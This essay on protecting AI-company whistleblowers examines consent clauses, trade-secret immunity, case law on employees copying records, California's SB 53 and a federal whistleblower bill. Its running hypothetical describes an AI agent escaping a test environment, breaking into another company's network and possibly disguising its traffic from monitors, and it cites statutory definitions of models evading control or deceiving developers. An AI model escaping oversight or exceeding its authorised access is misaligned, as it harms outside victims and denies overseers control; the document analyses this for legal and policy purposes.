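The best argument for restricting what insiders say, rather than only how their disclosures are used, is that a disclosure could teach strangers a harmful method. A judge can exclude evidence or award damages for a leaked trade secret, but cannot make strangers forget what they have learned. The people harmed would also be outsiders to the dispute between the employee and her company.

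The danger grows with the number of people who could disclose. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained that if any member of a group can act alone, the group's behaviour depends on whoever is most mistaken about the risk. Suppose twenty well-intentioned employees know the method, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that publishing it is harmless. The chance that at least one makes that mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

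Requiring several people's consent creates the reverse problem, because any one of them can wrongly block a warning. If three managers must approve it, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of wrongly blocking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. The managers also have a financial reason to lean towards refusal, so the true figure could well be higher. The argument is therefore a reason to consult somebody before publication, but not a particular reason to consult the company.

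Officials can learn most of what they need to know without the dangerous details. The colleague can report that the model gives a working method, how often it does so, and whether the company plans to release the model anyway, without repeating the method. An official who doubts her will eventually need to see the exchange, and should do so in a secure setting with a specialist. Withholding the method sometimes isn't enough, because merely learning that something is possible can save an attacker years of work. Even so, telling one cleared official is much safer than telling the world, and a consent clause that treats the two alike prevents the safer disclosure along with the dangerous one.

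Biologists have tried asking an outside body what to publish. In December 2011, a US government advisory board asked two journals to omit methods from papers about bird flu viruses that scientists had made transmissible between ferrets. Three months later, after reading revised versions, the board unanimously supported publishing one paper and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the other's main findings. These experts had no commercial interest in the answer, yet they disagreed and changed their minds, which is a reason to be modest about the judgment of any single employee or her employer.

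A company could also call every embarrassing result hazardous. Someone outside the company has to be able to examine the material and reject that label. Otherwise, the company could keep almost anything secret by claiming it is dangerous.

### When the institution is an AI developer

The reasons for government consent rules mostly assume that the agency is not a party to the dispute. According to a Justice Department brief, the EPA's rules exist to reserve staff time for official work, keep the agency impartial among private litigants and avoid spending public money on private disputes. An AI developer seldom has impartiality to preserve, because it is usually the defendant or the maker of the product in dispute. Taxpayers also don't pay for its engineers' time.

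AI developers can occasionally be bystanders to a lawsuit. If a divorce case depended on when someone had typed a message to a chatbot, the company might reasonably object to sending an engineer to court to explain its timestamps. It could already object under the ordinary rules on burdensome subpoenas, without a consent clause.

A developer also has different duties from a government department. A department can suppress evidence for bad reasons, but it has an inspector general, Congress can question it, and citizens can request its records. A developer's directors answer to shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must also consider a wider public purpose, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so being harmed by an undisclosed incident does not entitle a person to enforce it.

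AI also has no equivalent of the NTSB to collect the facts first. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they are in use, argues that aviation depends on keeping operators, regulators and investigators separate. Without that separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators to politicise them. A developer that adopted the NTSB's testimony rules today would impose the limits on witnesses without the public file that makes those limits tolerable.

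Developers' one good reply is that they guard things Commerce mostly does not. The most valuable are model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation report by Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack them, and an honest employee who describes a company's defences to a journalist could make several of those easier. A consent requirement will not stop a spy, who would not ask for consent. It might stop an employee who does not realise what she is giving away, but a rule limited to security details would do that equally well.

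Unrepaired flaws raise a similar concern. If the engineer explains how the agent escaped before her company has fixed the flaw, another agent or a human attacker might use it. Security researchers handle this by setting deadlines. Google's Project Zero normally gives other companies 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details if they haven't fixed it. This gives the affected company time, but it can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely by declining to answer. Some weaknesses in AI models may take longer than 90 days to fix or may have no complete fix, which supports waiting longer to publish technical details, but not hiding the incident from a regulator in the meantime.

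The developers' argument about frankness is harder to dismiss. Staff who expect every message to appear in a lawsuit may stop writing down their doubts, and a developer will probably be less safe if its researchers speak only in euphemisms. *Beyond Predictable Paths* makes the related point that companies may report less if they fear exposing intellectual property.

It is uncertain how much frankness would suffer. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), a university argued that professors would stop writing honest assessments of colleagues if investigators could read them. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to create a privilege for these assessments, reasoning that some professors might become less candid but others might support their criticisms with better examples. Keeping information from outsiders also does not guarantee that warnings are communicated well inside an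 organization, as shown by the signs OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack.

Hospitals have a compromise that would suit AI developers better than a general consent requirement. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 privileges analysis that a hospital prepares for an outside patient safety organisation, but not the patient's original medical records. A similar rule could protect a developer's candid discussion of why its agent escaped. The logs of the escape would remain available, and engineers could still tell the authorities what was in them.

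### Who decides, how fast, on what grounds and with what review

The arrangements that different institutions use differ in four respects, and these explain most of the difference between a safeguard and a veto.

| What someone wants | Who decides | How fast | Main grounds for refusal | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An NTSB investigator's testimony | The board's general counsel | Usually after the factual report is public | It is opinion, or available elsewhere | Federal court |
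| A cockpit recording | A judge | During the lawsuit | The published transcript is enough for a fair trial | Appeals court |
| A Commerce employee's testimony | The department's lawyers | No deadline for an answer | The department's interests | Federal court, sometimes with deference |
| An EU official's testimony in a national court | The official's institution | No deadline in the Staff Regulations | The Union's interests | EU Court of Justice |
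| A developer's consent under a typical clause | Its managers or lawyers | Usually no deadline | Whatever the company chooses | A court, often only after she has spoken |

Whether a consent requirement protects proceedings or suppresses scrutiny depends mostly on whether disclosure would harm the person deciding. The NTSB investigates other people's accidents, so disclosure rarely harms its general counsel. It would nearly always harm an AI developer's legal department, and written criteria cannot fully correct for that because the same department interprets them.

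Limiting the grounds for refusing consent can still reduce the damage. If a rule allows refusal only to protect a named privilege, a private person or a dangerous technical detail, the insider can argue that her disclosure threatens none of these. If the rule also allows refusal to protect the institution's interests, she can lose even after proving that the disclosure would hurt nobody.

Court review helps an insider much more before she speaks than afterwards. In *Davis Enterprises v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1989), the EPA argued that no court could review its refusal to let an employee give a deposition. The Third Circuit reviewed the refusal and upheld it, so the litigant at least got an answer without anyone risking a job. An engineer bound by a private contract often gets a ruling only after she has broken it.

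A slow decision can defeat all the other safeguards. Under the EPA's rules, an answer is due "as soon as practicable", which may be after the trial, and a developer can release a model while its lawyers are still considering whether an employee may warn anyone about it. A deadline helps only if missing it has a consequence, since the institution gains by waiting if silence counts as refusal. Treating silence as permission forces the institution to read the request and give a reason if it wants to refuse.

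## Copying and handing over company records

Even if a statute or a manager allows the engineer to talk about the break-in, she may have no right to take the logs, because they belong to the company. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems*, Judge Gould (2011) writes that General Dynamics, a supplier of military technology, had an employee promise not to remove confidential material without a corporate officer's written consent. An employee can break a clause like that by taking files, even if she never tells anyone what they contain.

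An engineer who plans to report anonymously may also identify herself by collecting evidence, because company systems often record who opened, downloaded or emailed a file. General Dynamics realised within days of Mary Cafasso's departure that she had taken thousands of its documents.

But without the logs, the engineer has only her word as evidence, and if the company denies the accusation, an official with many other complaints to handle may not investigate further. Whistleblowers Blog's *New Jersey Supreme Court Answers a Document Dilemma* describes how a company can forbid staff to take documents home, then dismiss or sue anyone who uses those documents to expose it.

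### The trade-secret immunity

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Much of what an AI developer logs could qualify. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 created an immunity for some people who disclose such secrets. The immunity is in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, after the criminal offences in the *Economic espionage* provisions.

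The immunity protects a person from criminal and civil liability "under any Federal or State trade secret law" for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers court filings under seal, which the public cannot read. Contractors and consultants have the same protection as employees.

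| Element | What the engineer can rely on | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Liability under trade secret law | No prosecution or lawsuit based on trade secrets | Dismissal; claims under contract, privacy or computer-crime law |
| A disclosure | Giving someone the log | Breaking into a system to get it |
| In confidence | A private report | Publication |
| To an official or a lawyer | Any federal, state or local official; her own lawyer | The press, a third-party evaluator, the company the agent broke into, foreign regulators |
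| Solely to report or investigate | A report with no other purpose | Leverage for a better severance payment |
| A suspected violation of law | A suspicion, without proof | A danger that breaks no law |

Before 2016, the exception covered only reports to a government body with lawful authority over the violation. The engineer no longer has to work out which body that is. She may also report to an official "indirectly", so she could argue that an evaluator such as METR was only passing her log on. That would be risky, because the evaluator would probably read the log for its own purposes first. There is much less doubt that her lawyer can pass it on.

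The company whose network the agent entered needs the log most urgently, because it has to find and repair the damage. But it is neither an official nor a lawyer, so the immunity would not cover the engineer if she sent the log directly to the company.

For AI safety, the requirement of a suspected violation is the most serious limit. A log of a break-in suggests a computer crime, so the engineer probably qualifies. Her colleague, who found that an unreleased model can explain how to make a virus more contagious, may qualify only if the company has also broken a law, for example by lying to investors about the result. Otherwise the company could still sue her, even if she sent the transcript in confidence to the right official. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets is more generous. It protects people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" in order to serve the general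 public interest, and it does not restrict them to a list of recipients.

The American immunity does not excuse unlawful access to the material. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken the main federal computer-crime statute by searching a database he was allowed to use, even though his purpose was improper. By that reasoning, the engineer commits no crime under the statute if she opens a log that her own account can open, though she might if she borrowed a colleague's password. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Cir. Rejects Computer Hacking Claims After Failed Merger* (2024) reports that the Sixth Circuit reached a similar result in 2024 for a company whose IT administrator had preserved emails for an expected lawsuit, though he was not acting against his employer.

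An employee may have to prove that she qualifies for the immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance manager who had given company documents to his lawyer asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the company's suit at the outset. The judge refused because nothing yet showed what the manager had taken or whether he had any other use for it. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a Pennsylvania ruling of March 2018 as the first to grant the immunity. In that case, a dismissed manager had disclosed the secrets to her lawyer under a court order, so the ruling is of limited help to someone who discloses secrets voluntarily.

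Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy on reporting violations. An employer that does neither can still sue, but under the federal act it cannot recover exemplary damages (extra damages meant as punishment) or legal fees from an employee it failed to notify. Criminal theft of a trade secret is harder to prove, because a prosecutor must show that the employee meant for someone other than the owner to benefit economically. An engineer who sends one log to an official probably has no such intention.

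### How courts judge employees who copied

Most decisions about employees copying company records come from discrimination and fraud cases, and a judge might treat a safety warning differently. In those cases, judges repeatedly consider how the employee got the documents, whether they were relevant to the wrongdoing, how many she took, who received them, and why she needed copies.

Kathleen Niswander lost her case mainly because the records she handed over were neither relevant nor needed. She was a claims adjuster who worked from home for Cincinnati Insurance, and she had joined a class action accusing the company of pay discrimination against women. Her lawyers asked her for any documents that might help. She had none about pay, so she sent papers that reminded her of times she believed her supervisor had retaliated against her. Some were claim files containing policyholders' personal information.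 The company dismissed her in December 2005 for breaching its privacy policy.

Niswander lost her job, and the Sixth Circuit ruled for the company. Judge Gilman (2008), in *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co*, reasoned that she could have taken notes of the incidents instead. He added that the analysis would have been different if the documents had reasonably supported her pay claim, or if she had reasonably believed that they did. Cincinnati Insurance had also sued her for taking its property, but it lost that claim in the trial court and did not appeal.

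The judges disagreed about employees who can preserve evidence without breaking company policy. Judge David McKeague thought they must always do so. Gilman would not go that far, because an employee who reasonably believes she is suffering discrimination might be justified in taking confidential papers to a lawyer for advice. Under McKeague's view, the engineer could not copy even one page if notes would be enough.

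Gilman also compared two earlier cases about how employees had obtained documents. O'Day, an employee of McDonnell Douglas Helicopter, searched his supervisor's desk on the night the company refused him a promotion, copied a file marked as personal and sensitive, and showed the contents to a colleague. The Ninth Circuit held that his conduct was not protected. Kempcke, an employee of Monsanto, came across documents on a computer the company had issued to him, gave them to his lawyer and refused to return them. The Eighth Circuit let his retaliation claim proceed because he had found the documents innocently and had not misused them. An engineer who finds a log while tracing a fault resembles Kempcke, but if she then looks for more, she begins to resemble Niswander, who had searched her own files for evidence.

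Cafasso, General Dynamics' chief scientist, ran into difficulty because of how much she copied. She believed the company was hiding inventions the army had a right to use. After learning that she would lose her job, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of data, or tens of thousands of pages. She looked only at file names and, when something seemed relevant, "just grabbed the whole folder". The files included lawyers' advice, other contractors' trade secrets and a patent application under a government secrecy order. She then sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent demands for money.

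The company countersued for breach of her confidentiality agreement and won. The Ninth Circuit saw "some merit" in her argument that courts should not enforce such agreements against people who expose fraud, but it did not decide the question, because no sensible exception would cover what she had done. An employee who relied on such an exception would have to show that removing the documents was "reasonably necessary" to pursue the claim. Her contact with government investigators did not excuse her either. Gould noted that even with all that material, her complaint did not identify a single false claim for payment. The Ninth Circuit also upheld the trial court's order that she pay some of the company's legal fees, although it accepted that the risk of discouraging others from exposing fraud generally counts against such awards.

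Joyce Quinlan also copied a large number of company records, and she won her case. She was head of human resources at Curtiss-Wright, an engineering company that had promoted a man she thought less qualified and made him her supervisor. She copied more than 1,800 pages that she had access to through her job, some containing colleagues' social security numbers and salaries, and gave them to her lawyer (Littler, 2010). Her lawyers used one of the documents, her new supervisor's performance appraisal, to question a witness in her discrimination suit, and the company dismissed her.

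The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the law did not protect Quinlan's copying but did protect her lawyers' use of the appraisal, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Reinstates Jury Verdict on Retaliation Claim*. The court reinstated a judgment that the Whistleblowers Blog put at $10,649,117. Justice Barry Albin, one of two dissenters, called the distinction between copying and use "hair-splitting", Greco reports. Proskauer's *New Jersey Supreme Court Leaves Employers With Little Protection* (2010) called the court's test "murky", though the firm had filed a brief in the case for an employers' association. The distinction makes an employee's protection depend partly on timing, because an employer that fires her as soon as it discovers the copying, before anyone uses the documents, may well win.

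Epstein Becker Green's *Court's Ruling That Employees Have No Blanket Entitlement* lists seven factors that New Jersey judges weigh when an employee has copied company documents. One is why the employee copied a document instead of describing it to her lawyer, who could have requested it in discovery.

An employee who wins a civil case, as Quinlan did, can still be prosecuted for taking documents. In *State v. Saavedra* (2015), an employee of a New Jersey school board had taken documents for her suit against it. After her lawyer handed them over in discovery, the board told the county prosecutor, and she was charged with official misconduct and theft (HRMA-NJ, *New Jersey Supreme Court's Saavedra Decision Serves as Warning to Employees*, 2015). The state's highest court let the charges stand, saying that *Quinlan* "did not endorse self-help as an alternative to the legal process" (quoted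 in Littler, *Quinlan Revisited*, 2015). The misconduct charge applies only to public employees, but private employees can also be charged with theft.

In Gilman, the court held that an employer can win even if it was mistaken about a breach, provided that it honestly believed the employee had broken the rules and dismissed her for that reason. In December 2024 the same court revived a suit by a claims manager at State Farm, another insurer. State Farm said it had dismissed her for sending confidential emails to outside addresses, but she said it was because she had told colleagues about a racist letter. The judges found enough evidence of a pretext for the case to continue, according to Mealey's *6th Circuit Reinstates State Farm Worker's Hostile Environment, Retaliation Claims* (2024). A developer that says it dismissed a researcher for mishandling information, as OpenAI did in autumn 2026,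 could face similar questions about its real reason.

### Subpoenas and the duty to preserve evidence

A subpoena requires its recipient to hand over records that would otherwise be risky to disclose. In federal civil cases, it covers documents in the recipient's "possession, custody, or control". A developer that receives a subpoena has to search its own systems and usually the work files on its employees' laptops. The engineer would give her copies to the company's lawyers, who would withhold privileged documents and produce the rest.

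If the subpoena names her personally, she must respond for any requested records she holds herself, such as a printout at home or a file in her private email, and her NDA does not excuse her from doing so. The company can still ask the judge to protect privileged or secret material, and a careful lawyer would give it time to do so. She should not fetch more logs from the company's servers to satisfy the subpoena, because being able to open a file does not necessarily give an employee the legal right to take it.

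An engineer who helped run the test may worry that handing over the company's records would incriminate her. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a person who keeps a company's records holds them on the company's behalf, and a company has no privilege against self-incrimination. So she normally could not use that privilege to withhold the records while she worked there. Appeals courts disagree about whether former employees can.

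A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must also keep the relevant evidence. A developer that knows its agent broke into another company's system has good reason to expect a lawsuit, so it should stop any automatic deletion of the logs. If the developer destroys the logs to deprive the other side of evidence, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that the logs were unfavourable to the developer, or can decide the case against it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not begun.

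None of this helps if the managers have not understood what the logs mean, because they then expect no lawsuit and routine deletion may remove the logs within weeks. That risk is probably the engineer's best reason for making a copy. Once she expects a dispute, though, she also has to preserve evidence, so she should not delete the copy even if having it frightens her or her employer demands that she delete it. Her lawyer can hold it until the two sides agree what to do with it or a judge decides.

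### Four sets of records

Suppose the engineer can access four sets of material: the log of the break-in, the team's full message archive, data about the company's customers, and the model's weights together with the results of hazardous tests.

Copying the single log is the most defensible option. She found it while doing her job, it bears directly on a possible crime, and it is short enough for her to read before she takes it. If she gives it only to a lawyer or an official, the trade-secret immunity probably applies. Her case is much stronger if the company is about to delete the log. She should not edit the file to make it safer, because the company could then accuse her of tampering. If the log shows how the agent got in, her lawyer can arrange a secure way to deliver it. Still, *Quinlan* suggests that her employer might lawfully fire her for copying it, and McKeague would ask why she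 had not taken notes instead.

The message archive may contain the most revealing evidence, such as an exchange in which a manager decides not to warn the other company. It will also contain legal advice, colleagues' private affairs and unrelated research. Copying all of it would repeat Cafasso's mistake. Copying one thread that the engineer has read and can connect to the break-in would be easier to justify. If a company lawyer took part in the thread, however, she should leave it where it is and describe it to her own lawyer without repeating the advice.

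Taking customers' data hurt Niswander's case, and the engineer has even less reason to take it. The customers are not involved in the dispute, and the trade-secret immunity does not cover privacy laws that may apply. If the agent exposed customers' data, she can report roughly how many people were affected, what kind of information was exposed and which system holds the list. An official who needs the names can require the company to supply them.

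Copying model weights is almost impossible to defend, because they are among the developer's most valuable secrets and by themselves do not show what happened during the break-in. If an authority needs to test the model, it can seek supervised access on the developer's own computers. Hazardous test results are better evidence, but the engineer can report them without copying the dangerous details, as her colleague can with the virus transcript. If the results reveal a danger but no violation, she also lacks the immunity, so an unnecessary copy creates legal risk as well as physical risk.

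### Pointing to the records

For everything except the log, and often for the log too, it is better to tell an authority exactly where the evidence is than to copy it. After work, the engineer can write down from memory the name of the system, the date and time of the break-in, the file's name, who else has seen it and when the company is due to delete it. The notes may still contain confidential information, so she should treat them with the same care and give them only to her lawyer or to an official. But the records stay with the company, and she avoids accidentally taking a customer's file or a lawyer's email.

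A precise demand for records is harder to resist than a vague one. A company could argue for months about the burden of producing "all records concerning safety", but a demand for one agent's activity log between two times on one night is hard to misunderstand. If the engineer is allowed to see the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, she can note that too. The hash does not reveal what is in the log, but it will no longer match if someone alters the file before producing it. This works only for a finished file, because each new entry in a log changes its hash.

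If the engineer describes the records instead of copying them, she depends on an official to believe her, have the power to demand the file, and act before the company deletes it. If the log will be deleted on Friday and no agency will answer before Monday, her notes may not preserve the evidence, and keeping a single copy in her lawyer's safe becomes much easier to justify.

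## Whistleblower protection for reports of AI danger

The trade-secret immunity can stop a developer from suing the engineer for giving a log to an official, but not from dismissing her for it. To keep her job or win compensation for losing it, she needs a whistleblower law that covers her report.

### The elements of a protected disclosure

Under nearly every whistleblower law, protection depends on who makes the report, what they report, whom they tell and what they believe. Someone who meets all four conditions has a remedy if her employer retaliates, but missing one usually defeats the claim, however serious the danger was. For example, if a law covers employees but not contractors, an employee and a contractor could send the same log to the same attorney general, and the company could lawfully end the contractor's assignment in response.

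The condition about belief is usually the easiest to meet, because the engineer does not have to be right. She generally needs only reasonable grounds, meaning that someone with her training and information could have drawn the same conclusion. This standard suits AI incidents, because she can see what the agent did but not what her managers did afterwards.

The remedy's value depends on who has to prove the employer's motive. Companies seldom write down that they dismissed someone for calling a regulator, so an employee who has to prove it may get nothing, however large the available award.

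### Dangers that break no law

The main difficulty in protecting AI whistleblowers is what they report, because most American laws that protect private employees cover only reports of violations. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack as an example. They imagine an OpenAI employee who realised before the attack that the system was dangerous and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected her, since no break-in had happened yet.

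Even the engineer, who has a break-in to report, may have trouble showing a violation. Computer-crime statutes mostly punish people who enter a system knowingly or intentionally, so if the agent broke in without instructions, her employer could argue that nobody committed a crime. To be protected, she needs only a reasonable belief that somebody did, but she might be out of work while a court decided whether her belief was reasonable.

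Her colleague with the virus transcript is in a worse position, because no general federal law forbids a company from building such a model. The 22 organisations that backed a federal whistleblower bill in June 2025 had such cases in mind. They wrote that insiders had often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office.

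A legislature can close this gap by protecting reports of danger whether or not anyone broke a law, as the federal bill would. It can also make careless handling of the danger illegal, so that protections for reporting violations apply. The European Union has roughly taken the second approach, and California has done some of both.

American laws usually protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, a phrase that comes from the law protecting federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit, which hears many of those employees' appeals, considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the U.S. Park Police, had told a newspaper that a shortage of officers endangered the public. She won her job back in 2011. By that test, the colleague's transcript seems to show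 a specific danger, especially if the company plans to release the model next month. A researcher who fears that a model several years away will escape human control would find it much harder to qualify, because he can say little about how likely the harm is or when it would happen.

Companies can object that a danger standard lets one employee's view of a disputed scientific question override her promise of confidentiality. This objection would be strong against a right to publish, but it is weaker when she may tell only officials, who can ask the company for its side before acting.

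### What California's SB 53 protects

California's AI safety law, SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its whistleblower provisions protect a "covered employee". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines the term as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

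A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk", even if nobody has broken a law. She may also report a violation of SB 53's safety rules. In either case, she needs reasonable cause to believe that her information shows the danger or violation.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

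- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form from sources other than such models. It also excludes the federal government's lawful activities. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion.

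The colleague's transcript fits this definition well, unless the method is already public. The engineer's case is harder to make. The threshold covers potential harm, so it does not matter that her employer's agent hurt nobody, but she would have to argue that an agent able to break into one company could foreseeably break into a hospital network or a payment system and cause enough harm to meet the threshold. Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for setting the threshold this high, and compare it unfavourably with the federal "substantial and specific" standard.

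She might do better to look for a violation of SB 53, which requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. If her employer promised in its framework to review every escape from a test environment and didn't review this one, she can report a violation of state law. A vague framework would give her less to report, so a company can narrow its employees' protection by promising less. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

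The company's silence about the break-in may not be a violation. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. An incident that hurts nobody can still qualify if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and did so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If the engineer's logs show the agent disguising its traffic from the company's monitors, she should mention that in the first paragraph of her report.

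### Recipients, contracts and proof under SB 53

A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She may use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, which takes incident reports from the public, so a safety researcher who filled in that office's form would have to rely on another law for protection. The list also omits the state legislature, third-party evaluators, journalists and the company whose system the agent entered. A member of Congress might count as a federal authority, but the act does not define the term.

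SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public-records requests. The attorney general can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must also publish an annual summary of the reports without identifying details. These rules give developers much of the secrecy they can reasonably ask for, but don't let them decide which reports reach an official.

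The act forbids a developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" any policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, so such a clause is illegal even if the company never invokes it. A developer therefore could not require a member of its safety team to get the legal department's written consent before contacting any government agency. Developers must also display a notice of these rights at work or send one to covered employees every year.

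Large developers must run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that her information shows a catastrophic danger or a violation. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and, at least quarterly, share reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any accused in the report. The law lets the company design the channel, provided that it is "reasonable". However, the facts in an anonymous report may reveal who wrote it. If only three people have opened a log, a manager who reads a complaint about it can probably guess which of them complained.

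If the company dismisses her, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. It might meet that standard if it had discovered that she also copied customers' files, but probably not if it relied on a sudden complaint about her attitude.

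A court can order a company to reinstate a dismissed whistleblower while her case continues if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten her colleagues into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. Reinstatement could matter more to her than damages, because an employee who stays on the payroll can keep earning her equity. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

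People working on government projects could lose these rights under a separate clause. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a military contract with its own secrecy terms might override it.

### Whether SB 53 covers too few people

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credited SB 53 with recognising that employees need a secure channel, protecting internal reports and making companies post notices of employees' rights. The main complaint about the act is that it covers too few people. The engineer found the logs while looking into a fault, and if her job is to keep servers running, the company can say she was never responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. Employers also write the job descriptions that a court would read to decide whether she was.

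Many whistleblowers have lost cases because of narrow definitions of this kind. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at listed companies. In 2010 Senators Patrick Leahy and Charles Grassley, who had written its whistleblower provision, objected that the Labor Department had read the law so narrowly that it dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) that many failed because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

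Defenders of SB 53 can reply that California already protects the employees SB 53 doesn't cover. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in any job who report suspected violations of federal, state or local law to a government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor or a colleague who can investigate. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees outside its definition, including the right to report violations of SB 53. Section 1102.5 therefore protects a server engineer who tells the Office of Emergency Services that her employer misled the public about catastrophic risk. The burden of proof is the same as under SB 53, and another statute, SB 497, creates a rebuttable presumption of retaliation if the employer punishes her within 90 days.

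This reply works for violations but not for dangers that break no law. If the colleague with the virus transcript belongs to the safety team, SB 53 protects her warning. If she works on the user interface and came across the answer by accident, her warning is protected only if it reports a violation, and there may not be one. The law already requires reasonable cause, and an interface designer with the transcript has as much of it as anyone. That weakens a possible defense of the distinction, that safety staff are better judges of catastrophic risk and will raise fewer false alarms. Contractors are worse off still, because both provisions protect only employees.

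### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with three Democratic and two Republican co-sponsors. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors of any business, regardless of their job title or whether the business trains frontier models.

They could report two kinds of problem. The first, an "AI security vulnerability", is a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign government, steal or otherwise acquire technology at or beyond the state of the art. Unsecured model weights would qualify, but an agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company's systems normally would not, because nobody has acquired the developer's technology.

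The engineer would instead report an "AI violation", which means either a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. She could argue that not warning the other company was such a failure, even if the break-in was no crime. She would need only a reasonable belief that the conduct was an AI violation.

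The bill protects reports to the attorney general, to regulators and law enforcement agencies, and to any member or committee of Congress. It also protects an employee's reports to a supervisor or to a colleague who she reasonably believes can deal with the problem. It covers testimony in an agency's case or a congressional investigation but not for a private litigant, so an engineer who gave evidence for the hacked company in its own lawsuit would need protection from another law. The bill also covers only a "lawful act", so an employee who broke the law to get her evidence could lose its protection.

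Someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The burden of proof is essentially the same as in California. A successful claimant would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages that include her legal costs.

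Under the bill, a whistleblower would have 90 days to file an initial complaint, because the bill borrows the complaint procedure of a statute that protects airline employees. The bill's six-year limit applies to lawsuits. Legal 500 describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years to file a claim, and an employee who relied on that description and waited a year might miss the deadline for the initial complaint.

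No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not require private arbitration or mediation first. That would be a substantial change for the AI industry, where a private arbitrator might otherwise decide whether a safety warning justified a dismissal.

### Objections to the federal bill from its supporters

Sayidali and colleagues call Grassley's bill the strongest proposal before Congress, mainly because it covers dangers that are still lawful. They and their co-author Mark Gitau still want several changes. Two of them work for organisations that advise on AI whistleblowing, so they naturally favour broad protection, but their most important objection concerns the drafting. The bill requires a "failure to appropriately respond", which Gitau and colleagues point out no earlier federal whistleblower law does. An employee would have to show something about both the danger and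 the company's response. Because the bill does not define an appropriate response, the company could point to a meeting or a memo and argue that it had responded.

Gitau and colleagues probably overstate the burden when they say a whistleblower must establish both facts, since the bill requires only a reasonable belief. The wording would still harm people who speak early. If the colleague calls a regulator on the day she finds the virus transcript, she can report a danger but not a failure to respond to it, because the company has not had time to respond. If she waits for a failure, the company may release the model first. Deleting the phrase, as they propose, would solve this.

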